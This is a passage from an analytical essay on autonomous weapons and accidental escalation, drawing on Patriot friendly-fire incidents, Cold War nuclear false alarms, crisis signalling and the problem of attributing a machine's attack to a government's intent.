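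Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any launch. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the missile, found none and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile.

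The standby rule partly supports Perrow's point about safety devices, because it added a step that looked like preparation but in effect gave permission to fire. However, the rule did not cause the false track, and without it the automatic mode would have fired sooner.

Automation bias contributed to both accidents. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The crew that shot down the Tornado was formally in the loop but accepted the software's identification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

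It is less clear that these accidents were unavoidable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley thinks researchers can predict the kinds of error well but not their number or timing. This supports a modest version of Perrow's theory, in which people foresee the type of accident and still fail to prevent it. The strong version is hard to test, because after an accident almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled.

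### Why rare faults become likely

Patriot fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also compares these errors with the number of times a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, there were millions of such occasions, and by that measure mistakes were extremely rare.

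With a fault rate of *p*, the chance of at least one fault in *n* encounters is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault occurs once in a million encounters, the chance of at least one fault in two million encounters is about 86%. The average number of faults is two, as in Iraq, and the chance of two or more is 59%. A system ten times as reliable would lower the chance of at least one to 18%, but ten times as many encounters would raise it back to 86%. If 200 armed drones patrolled a disputed sea and each passed 30 other craft a day, they would reach two million encounters in 11 months, without any war.

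### When every weapon has the same fault

Engineers often reach a failure rate such as one in a million by combining safeguards. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 encounters, all three fail together once in a million. But if a single event disables all three once in 1,000 encounters, they fail together about 1,000 times as often. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards or machines at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, for example, an earthquake cut off the grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

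The three safeguards that failed in the Tornado case (the classification software, the IFF and the operator) were less independent than Scharre's count implies. The software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew had learned to trust the software. The missing communications equipment left the crew without the wider air picture and may also have kept the unencrypted codes from reaching the battery.

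When a whole force runs identical software, its machines share the same flaws. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters lost all their computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their faults are independent, about one drone attacks the wrong target each day. If they share one flaw, nothing happens on most days, but about once in three years all 1,000 attack the wrong targets together. The average number of errors is the same, but a government could explain one stray drone as a malfunction far more easily than 1,000.

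Scharre argues that people are more resilient because thousands of soldiers will almost never make exactly the same mistake. His argument depends on soldiers judging for themselves. If the official account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, crews in three places made the same mistake. Crews who all accept the same software's answer lose much of the variety that Scharre values.

### Damage potential

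The factors in Scharre's damage potential, the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it, fit roughly into a formula:

damage potential ≈ *N* × *h* × (the smaller of *r* × *t* and *m*).

Here *N* is the number of weapons with the fault, *h* the harm from one wrong attack, *r* the number of wrong attacks per hour, *t* the hours until somebody stops them and *m* the number of munitions each weapon carries.

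Scharre compares weapons that might all use the same faulty radar seeker. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only one wrong target, after which the operator can stop firing. The Harpy can also hit only one wrong target, but it searches for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. A fully autonomous drone could carry several missiles and stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

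Suppose 50 such drones carry six missiles each, and each drone fires one missile at a wrong target every ten minutes. If stopping them takes half an hour, they make 150 wrong attacks. If it takes an hour or more, they make 300 and run out of missiles. If a person had to approve each attack and noticed the fault after each drone's first mistake, there would be at most 50 wrong attacks.

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon can't be recovered. But a commander can send an armed drone on patrol in a crisis without having decided to fight, and an error by the drone might start the fighting.

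### The reply from high-reliability theory

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control looked complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. High-reliability theory attributes this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks that catch errors, and staff who report mistakes so that others can learn from them. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. Hawley thinks the Army's Patriot units did not meet this standard, partly because operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

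Air traffic control is weaker evidence against Perrow's normal accident theory than it seems. Controllers can hold aircraft on the ground or make them circle, so the system has slack that an air defense battery under missile attack does not.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, which favoured high-reliability theory. But Sagan found a long record of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained it better. For example, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a communications failure. In January 1968 a cabin fire brought down one of these bombers near the base with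 four hydrogen bombs aboard. Had one exploded, it might have been mistaken for an attack, the kind of error the flights were meant to prevent. Sagan also found that military organisations tended to play down near misses to protect their reputations, which prevented them from learning.

### Accidents since 2024

High-reliability theorists often cite the US Navy as an example, and a friendly-fire incident has since tested their theory. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. According to the Navy's investigation, as described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), IFF had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network that shares tracks between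 ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's crew wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology but mostly blamed the commanding officer. A person chose to fire, so the accident was more like the Tornado case than a failure of an autonomous weapon. The IFF and data-sharing problems were also much the same as those 21 years earlier.

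U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) covers three more accidents on the same deployment. The carrier collided with a merchant ship, a jet rolled out of its hangar bay during a sharp turn to evade a missile, and another jet went into the sea after an arresting wire failed. Nobody died in the four accidents, and one deployment is not enough evidence to refute a theory. But the Navy listed low staffing, insufficient training and the strain of combat among the causes of the wire failure. Reliability that depends on practice and rest is likely to decline in a long war.

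People can also repeat an error without help from software. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have hit all three jets with three missiles.

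In July 2026, a drone that chose its own target killed people in Zaporizhzhia, in the clearest recent accident with such a weapon. The drone had little damage potential by Scharre's measure because it could explode only once, but other drones of its type may have the same navigation fault.

### What an enemy changes

The systems Perrow described fail when rare circumstances coincide, and an enemy can look for those circumstances and recreate them. If it learned which radar signal makes a battery report a false missile, it could trigger that one-in-a-million fault whenever it chose, in every battery with the same software. An ordinary attack can also lead to an accident. The Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that the Truman's aircraft had bombed that evening, struck back sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders switched some strike aircraft to air defence. The change surprised the Gettysburg's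 captain and added to the confusion.

High-reliability organisations depend on practice in familiar conditions and on being able to stop. In war, the enemy deliberately changes the conditions, and stopping may be the most dangerous choice. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission in time, and that, luckily, no more of them came.

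## Human hesitation as a brake on escalation

Step 3 of the argument is that an exchange between opposing machines moves too fast for people to intervene. That matters only if people would have used the time well. Evidence that they would comes mostly from the Cold War, when officers several times saw signs of an attack and held back. Some writers conclude that delay, fear, fatigue and slow communication have given people time to learn that an alarm was false, and that automation removes this protection. The main evidence is three incidents, and historians dispute the popular version of each.

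### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, crews in the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

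NORAD's computers were running software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "inexplicably" reached the live display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Most accounts instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

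The officers on duty could recognise the false alarm from their data, without relying on a hunch. In an explanation written for President Carter and forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown reported that officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites had registered no launches. Senior officers judged the attack false in under six minutes and never convened the conference that would have included the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time NORAD took to be confident at eight minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension between the superpowers made people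 sceptical from the beginning.

Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later defence secretary, gives a more dramatic version, which he heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

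Gates's story may instead be about the night of 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip at NORAD sent out false warnings by replacing zeros with 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), puts the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom monitored the warning call that night and described it as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. Whichever night it was, Brzezinski waited because he wanted confirmation, not because he doubted the alarm, and people with access to other sensors found the mistake.

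### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1979. The broadcaster RFE/RL notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told The Washington Post that he and his colleagues spent 15 seconds in shock. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which repeats the interview, says that he decided the alarm was false in under five minutes.

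Stanislav Petrov had several reasons to doubt the missile alert. He expected a real attack to begin with a barrage, and he distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he added that the alert looked too strong. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could do so under the conditions that night. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, though the protocol required him to rely on the computer. He telephoned army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

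Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world, but Horowitz probably goes too far in writing that nuclear war could "easily" have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. The computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically, and at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's post and a decision. Soviet plans at the time also called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If everyone had believed the warning, the General Staff might have brought its forces to readiness, which would have been dangerous but would not have been a launch. Petrov couldn't know what his superiors would do, and he deserves the credit he gets. But on this account the stronger brake was the Soviet leadership's deliberate policy of waiting.

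### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, described the scene aboard in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting. After about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

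Two other members of the crew described a further crisis after B-59 had surfaced, according to Peace News's summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy. An American aircraft flew over with its searchlight on and fired tracer bullets close to the submarine. Savitsky thought he was under attack, hurried below and ordered the torpedo prepared. The signals officer, following him with a searchlight, got stuck in the conning tower. Arkhipov, still outside, saw an American destroyer signalling an apology by lamp and shouted down to stop. The National Security Archive (2022) gives another submarine commander's version, in which the signals officer and his equipment blocked Savitsky's own way down, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

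None of the men who described this order witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he does not mention the order in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997). He said that the searchlight blinded the captain, Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders", and that once Savitsky could see again it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. Arkhipov was defending the navy's reputation against a newspaper article about the nuclear torpedo, so his omission is weak evidence against the order. It is also unclear how close the torpedo came to launch, since two other officers would have had to confirm the order, according to a press report hosted by the National Security Archive.

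### Which kinds of friction helped

Most of the friction aboard B-59 made things worse. Heat, exhaustion and the lack of contact with Moscow pushed Savitsky towards firing. Arkhipov recalled that the submarines followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio and learned only after they got home how close war had been. But a delay of a minute or two helped, because in that time a blinded man recovered his sight or a colleague read a signal.

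Time was useful in all three incidents because somebody used it to consult a source other than the one that had raised the alarm. In 1979 that source was the satellites and radars. Petrov relied on the radar operators and his own idea of how a war would start, and Arkhipov relied on a signal lamp. Fear may have made people careful in 1979 and 1983, but nothing suggests that fatigue helped. The incidents therefore support a narrower claim, that delay prevents escalation when independent information can arrive before the decision and somebody has the authority to act on it.

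This supports step 3 for some exchanges but not others. Officers in 1979 needed up to a minute to notice that something was wrong and six to eight minutes to be sure. Long-range missiles leave about that much time. The swarms in the earlier model would have multiplied their first attack a hundredfold in 34 seconds, before any of these officers had finished checking.

### The Vincennes and the Korean airliner

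People can also use their time badly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter and told him it was descending towards the ship. The cruiser's Aegis combat system recorded that it was climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that men under stress had fitted the data to the attack they expected. The captain of a frigate nearby had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

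The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted faulty software, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from their system. A rule that blocked missile launches against climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, but extra time might not have. Soviet air defences had followed the Korean airliner for about two hours before a pilot shot it down.

This comparison weakens the case for relying on human hesitation, because the early stages of a flash war would look more like these two cases than like the alarms of 1979 and 1983. An officer who thinks a mistake could start a nuclear war has a very strong reason to doubt the alarm, but one protecting a ship from a single aircraft may think that doubting it is more dangerous than trusting it.

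### Alarms that left no story

The famous near misses are also a biased sample. If a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, there might be no surviving record of it. The record would then contain only alarms that people caught, whether people catch 99% of them or half. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because officers dismiss most false alarms so quickly that nobody writes about them.

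Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. They took four events to the next level, which brings in the most senior officers, and none to the level that includes the president. This count is better evidence than three anecdotes because it includes the uneventful cases. But by the rule of three, 147 alarms without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2% per alarm, and none of them occurred during a crisis like that of 1962. According to the archive's 2012 account, Scott Sagan argued that a false alarm during a confrontation, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, could have made officers launch bombers or do something worse.

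Better equipment would reduce the need for human hesitation but not remove it. After 1979 NORAD built a separate test facility so that test data could not get into the live system again, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Better satellites would not have confused sunlight with rocket flames, and a reliable radio link might have calmed Savitsky. But warning sensors have to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also pick up things that are not launches. GAO concluded that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Improved sensors make false alarms rarer, but the remaining ones will be those the designers did not foresee.

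### Building a weapon that waits

Software could do much of what the officers did. In June 1980 the command posts decided within minutes that the warnings were false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the screens followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A program can make all these checks. Before the incident, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. A drone could follow a similar rule and hold fire until a second kind of sensor confirmed the attack.

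Judging whether an apparent attack makes sense is a weaker safeguard than confirming it with an independent source. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. That reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the massive attack that officers expected, and an enemy who knew it could begin with five missiles. Independent confirmation worked in both cases, but it requires sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect the missile itself, so one cause rarely fools both. Two drones with the same camera and software would make the same mistake, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

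What waiting costs depends on how likely the attack is. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* what a force loses by waiting if it is real, and *M* what it loses by firing if it is false. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *M*.

In the earlier example of a good sensor and an unlikely attack, only about a third of alarms were real, so waiting has the lower expected loss unless *L* is more than twice *M*. For a swarm on patrol in peacetime, *L* is the loss of some drones and *M* could be a war. Hesitating is less dangerous for uncrewed weapons than for crewed ones, because nobody aboard dies if they wait too long.

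In wartime, if the chance of attack before the alarm is 20%, the same alarm is about 96% likely to be real, and waiting is the better choice only if *L* is less than about a twenty-fifth of *M*. *M* is also smaller, because the two sides are already fighting. A sensible designer would therefore include a slow setting and a quick one, and somebody would have to decide when to switch. Governments raise the readiness of their forces in a crisis, so the quick setting is likely to be on while war is still avoidable and a false alarm could do the most harm.

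The weapon may also have too little time to wait. A five-second check is feasible against a drone that needs 18 seconds to cover a kilometre, but not against a missile that covers the same distance in less than one. An enemy can also exploit the rule by jamming the second sensor so that confirmation never comes. The designers must then choose between letting the weapon fire on one sensor, which removes the safeguard, and letting it wait while the enemy attacks. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry about people when they asked whether the controllers who dealt so well with false data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed it.

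Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel conditions because they can only follow the instructions they have. A programmer might think to require radar confirmation, but it is harder to imagine one in 1962 planning for a ship to apologize by signal lamp to the submarine it was chasing.

### Whether people still overrule the software

Keeping a person in the loop preserves this brake only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine. The Patriot crews rarely did, and officers approving more than 1,000 targets a day in Iran had little time to do so.

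Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency in an experiment published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse at catching errors. But the participants were members of the public at no personal risk, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired crew would act if it thought a missile was coming.

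In his 2026 article Horowitz extends the idea to whole armed forces. He expects an early period of hype, when users trust a new system more than it deserves and stop looking for its mistakes. A "trust gap" may follow, when users still doubt the system after it has improved. If he is right, errors like those of the Patriot crews would be most common at first, and people would later overrule correct software, as the crew of the Vincennes in effect did. Horowitz calls the evidence on how armed forces will build AI into their nuclear systems "nascent" at best.

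Experience with a reliable system may also make people less likely to hesitate. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new and he knew they had flaws. An officer who has seen a system give correct warnings for ten years has much less reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

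## Signals, intent and attribution when machines act

In step 4 of the argument, leaders treat a clash between machines as an attack or as a reason to strike. The clash may be over before they hear of it, so their response depends on what they think the other government meant by it. Governments usually judge intent from the behavior of the other side's forces, which is often meant to be noticed.

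### How states signal in a crisis

A captain who wants another ship to leave can shadow it, point a targeting radar at it or fire a warning shot into the sea. These steps hurt nobody but show that worse could follow. Holding fire is also a signal, because it shows that a captain who could have shot wants to stop there.

Military signals can be ambiguous even when people send them. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025), Chinese J-15 fighters from the carrier Liaoning pointed their radar at Japanese F-15s near Okinawa on 6 December 2025, for about three minutes in the afternoon and again in an evening incident that lasted about half an hour. AFP's *Tokyo says Chinese jets locked radar onto Japan fighters* (2025) notes that fighters use the same radar to search and to aim weapons. The Aviationist's *Chinese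 J-15s 'Lock On' JASDF F-15s Near Okinawa* (2025) adds that newer radars make routine tracking harder to tell from a threat. Goytia's *Japan Warns China After J-15 Radar Lock Near Okinawa* (2025) reports that the two governments gave conflicting accounts.

Navies can make their intentions clearer by giving notice. When a Chinese destroyer held a live-fire drill off Okinotori, Japan's southernmost island, in July 2026, the Chinese warships notified nearby vessels just before it began, according to *Japan raises safety concern over Chinese destroyer's live-fire drills* (Yamaguchi, 2026). Japan still complained that the firing might have endangered ships.

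A signal also has to be believable, which is difficult because a bluffing government makes the same threats as a determined one. The usual answer is a costly signal, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if it fails to follow through. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* credits the political scientist James Fearon with two versions. A government can sink costs, for example by moving a fleet at great expense, or tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Either can make a threat believable if a bluffing government would be unwilling to accept the loss.

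Audiences are harder to persuade than the theory of costly signaling suggests. In three controlled experiments reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), participants with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

### Missed signals and unintended ones

A warning shot works because the person who sees it is frightened and understands that the shooter missed on purpose. The software that steers an autonomous boat feels no fear, and it recognises a warning only if its designers programmed it to. It may classify the splash as irrelevant and hold its course, which the captain who fired will probably take as defiance. Because a deliberate miss looks much like a bad shot to a sensor, the software may also classify the shot as an attack.

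Autonomous weapons can also keep fighting after a ceasefire if no one can reach them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a war in the South China Sea in which the United States and China destroy each other's communications satellites. The United States has already sent out autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but one submersible, which cannot be told of it, sinks a cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

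Leys connects this to Schelling's point that a threat works only with a credible assurance that the side making it will stop if the other complies. Some Japanese soldiers kept fighting for years after 1945 because they did not know or believe that the war had ended. They were too weak to make Japan's promise of peace worthless, but a few armed submersibles that kept fighting might be strong enough to undermine such a promise.

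An autonomous weapon's actions can also be read as signals that nobody intended. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 and its four autonomous escorts. One escort, too close to the F-35 to shoot safely, rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys thinks autonomous weapons may make such confrontations more frequent but less dangerous, since no pilot dies and leaders face less pressure for revenge. That seems right when both sides lose only machines, but it offers little reassurance if an autonomous weapon kills someone.

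Less dramatic behaviour could also mislead. If a software update made every western patrol boat follow eastern vessels at 300 metres instead of 800, the eastern navy would see closer shadowing throughout the strait and could reasonably conclude that the western government had changed its orders. A boat that failed to detect an intruder would seem to be holding fire on purpose, and the intruder's commander might expect the same restraint next time. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that people tend to see intention where there is none, and warns that automation could make it harder for states to send and interpret signals.

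### Policy or malfunction

When an officer fires without orders, the government can question the officer and compare the answer with what headquarters said, but after a clash between machines there may be nothing left to examine. In Leys's scenario, a war in the South China Sea begins when an autonomous American aircraft classifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and attacks first. The fight destroys both machines and their logs, so neither side can find out why the machines acted.

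The Defense Science Board suggested in 2016 that autonomous weapons carry a "black box" that records the reasons for their actions. Leys doubts that a report written afterwards would help much once two armed forces are fighting. The other side would also have to believe the record was genuine.

### An autonomous boat rams a patrol vessel

Suppose a western autonomous boat rams a crewed eastern patrol vessel in the disputed strait, and two sailors drown. Within an hour the western government says the boat malfunctioned. That may be true, or the government may have ordered the ramming to test the eastern reaction. A third party may have taken control of the boat. Or the boat may have worked as designed, following instructions to block intruders even at some risk of collision, in which case someone accepted the risk of a ramming without choosing this one.

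Eastern leaders can learn something from the circumstances, though each clue has an innocent and a guilty reading.

| What eastern officers observe | What it suggests | Why they can't be sure |
|---|---|---|
| The boat turned to follow the vessel and sped up | An order, or an instruction to block intruders | A boat that misidentified the vessel as a practice target would do the same |
| Other western forces were on normal duty | A fault, since a government planning an attack would prepare for the reply | A government that wanted to deny the attack would also keep them on normal duty |
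| All the western boats stopped soon afterwards | A fault that their owner is trying to contain | The owner may want to look innocent |
| Another boat rams a vessel the next day | A policy, if people were steering | Boats with identical software share the same flaws |

If two human captains ram foreign vessels on consecutive days, they probably had orders, but leaders cannot draw that conclusion when two boats running the same program do it.

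Let *q* be the chance that the western government did not intend the ramming. Eastern leaders consider three replies: a protest and a demand for an inquiry, a warning that they will sink any autonomous boat that comes within 500 metres of their ships, and an attack on the base that controls the boats. The table gives invented losses for the eastern side.

| Reply | Loss if it was a fault | Loss if it was deliberate | Average loss |
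|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 0 | 60 | 60 − 60*q* |
| Exclusion zone | 10 | 35 | 35 − 25*q* |
| Attack on the base | 100 | 20 | 20 + 80*q* |

Attacking the base has the lowest average loss only if *q* is below about 14%. The exclusion zone is best between 14% and 71%, and a protest is best above that. The exclusion zone is best over such a wide range because it protects eastern crews whether the boats are faulty or following orders.

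Waiting is more dangerous in a crisis, because a deliberate ramming might be the start of a larger attack. If this adds 60 to the losses from a protest and from the exclusion zone in the deliberate case, leaders would attack the base when they thought the chance of a fault was below 45%, rather than below 14%. Leaders who put that chance at 30% would therefore set up the exclusion zone in a quiet year and attack in a tense one, on the same evidence.

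### Malfunction as a way out

Leys argues that a possible malfunction could help leaders avoid a war. In Leys's scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians, and Russia says its automatic targeting system may have failed. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia, can reply that an accident does not require a military response and ask instead for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. Leys accepts that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible and retaliate to protect their credibility.

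In 2022 Britain accepted Russia's explanation that a missile release was a malfunction, in a case involving crewed aircraft. On 29 September a Russian Su-27 fighter released a missile near an unarmed British RC-135 surveillance plane over the Black Sea, and Russia blamed a technical fault. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, raised the matter directly with his Russian counterpart and told Parliament, "Our analysis would concur it was a malfunction", according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-27 Released Missile During Intercept Of British RC-135 Spy Plane*.

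A year later the BBC published a different account. In its report, carried by RNZ (2023), three Western defence sources said the Russian pilot had believed he had permission to fire and that the first of his two missiles had missed. The Moscow Times' *Russian Warplane Intentionally Targeted British Spy Plane in Near Shoot-Down* (2023) reports that the controller on the ground had told him, "You have the target". Associated Press' *Russian pilot tried to shoot down British air force plane, report says* (2023) adds that the other Russian pilot tried to make him stop. The evidence came from radio messages that the British plane had intercepted, so British officials may have had reason to doubt Russia's explanation when they accepted it.

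The episode is good evidence that a claim of malfunction can calm a dangerous incident even when it is probably false. It also shows why people worry that governments will abuse such claims, because Russia seems to have suffered little for making one. A government could order its boats to ram a rival's vessels, apologise for a software fault each time and gradually drive the rival out of the strait. Even an honest government would have less reason to test its weapons carefully if its rivals accepted every apology.

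Blaming a machine may also make the victim angrier. Just Security describes research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown, than after an error by an AI-directed system. The experts may want to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". If leaders react similarly, the way out Leys describes will work less well for autonomous weapons than it did for the Su-27.

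In theory, costly signals can make the excuse of a malfunction harder to abuse. Suppose that after studying the wreck, eastern leaders put the chance of a fault at 20%. A western statement blaming a malfunction should not change their minds, because a guilty government would say the same. But suppose the western government keeps every boat of that type in port for a month and lets eastern engineers inspect the software. If 80% of innocent governments would do this but only 5% of guilty ones would, eastern leaders should raise their estimate to 80%, and a protest becomes their best reply.

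An innocent government might still refuse, because the inspection would show a rival how to defeat its boats and the month in port would leave the strait unguarded. These sacrifices make the gesture convincing, and they are greatest in a crisis, when the victim most needs to be convinced. Judging by the receivers in Quek's experiments, some victims would not be persuaded even if the government agreed.

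### Catalytic escalation

An outsider may also have deliberately staged an incident that neither side intended, to provoke escalation between them, which is known as catalytic escalation. According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn listed catalytic war in 1962 as one of four kinds of war, along with war by accident, by miscalculation and by calculation. Kahn also warned that the danger of "arranged accidents" would grow as small states acquired nuclear weapons. By then there was already academic literature on the idea, including *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962).

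The main Cold War fear about catalytic war was that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and is left unchanged. No catalytic nuclear war happened, and many analysts thought the idea unworkable.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the concept of catalytic nuclear war. In *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), he argues that provoking others is becoming a more accessible alternative to building a nuclear device. His shorter version for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a hidden attacker strikes two rivals and each blames the other. In another of his scenarios, somebody floods the internet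 with fake satellite images of one state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first.

Fake information can reach leaders. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious, and the exchange did not escalate. Johnson accepts that his scenarios could also end harmlessly if software detected the fake or one government privately reassured the other. The scenarios describe what could happen but give little idea of how likely it is. The attacker would also have to stay hidden and expect to escape the war it started, which would be hard to count on in a nuclear war between neighbours.

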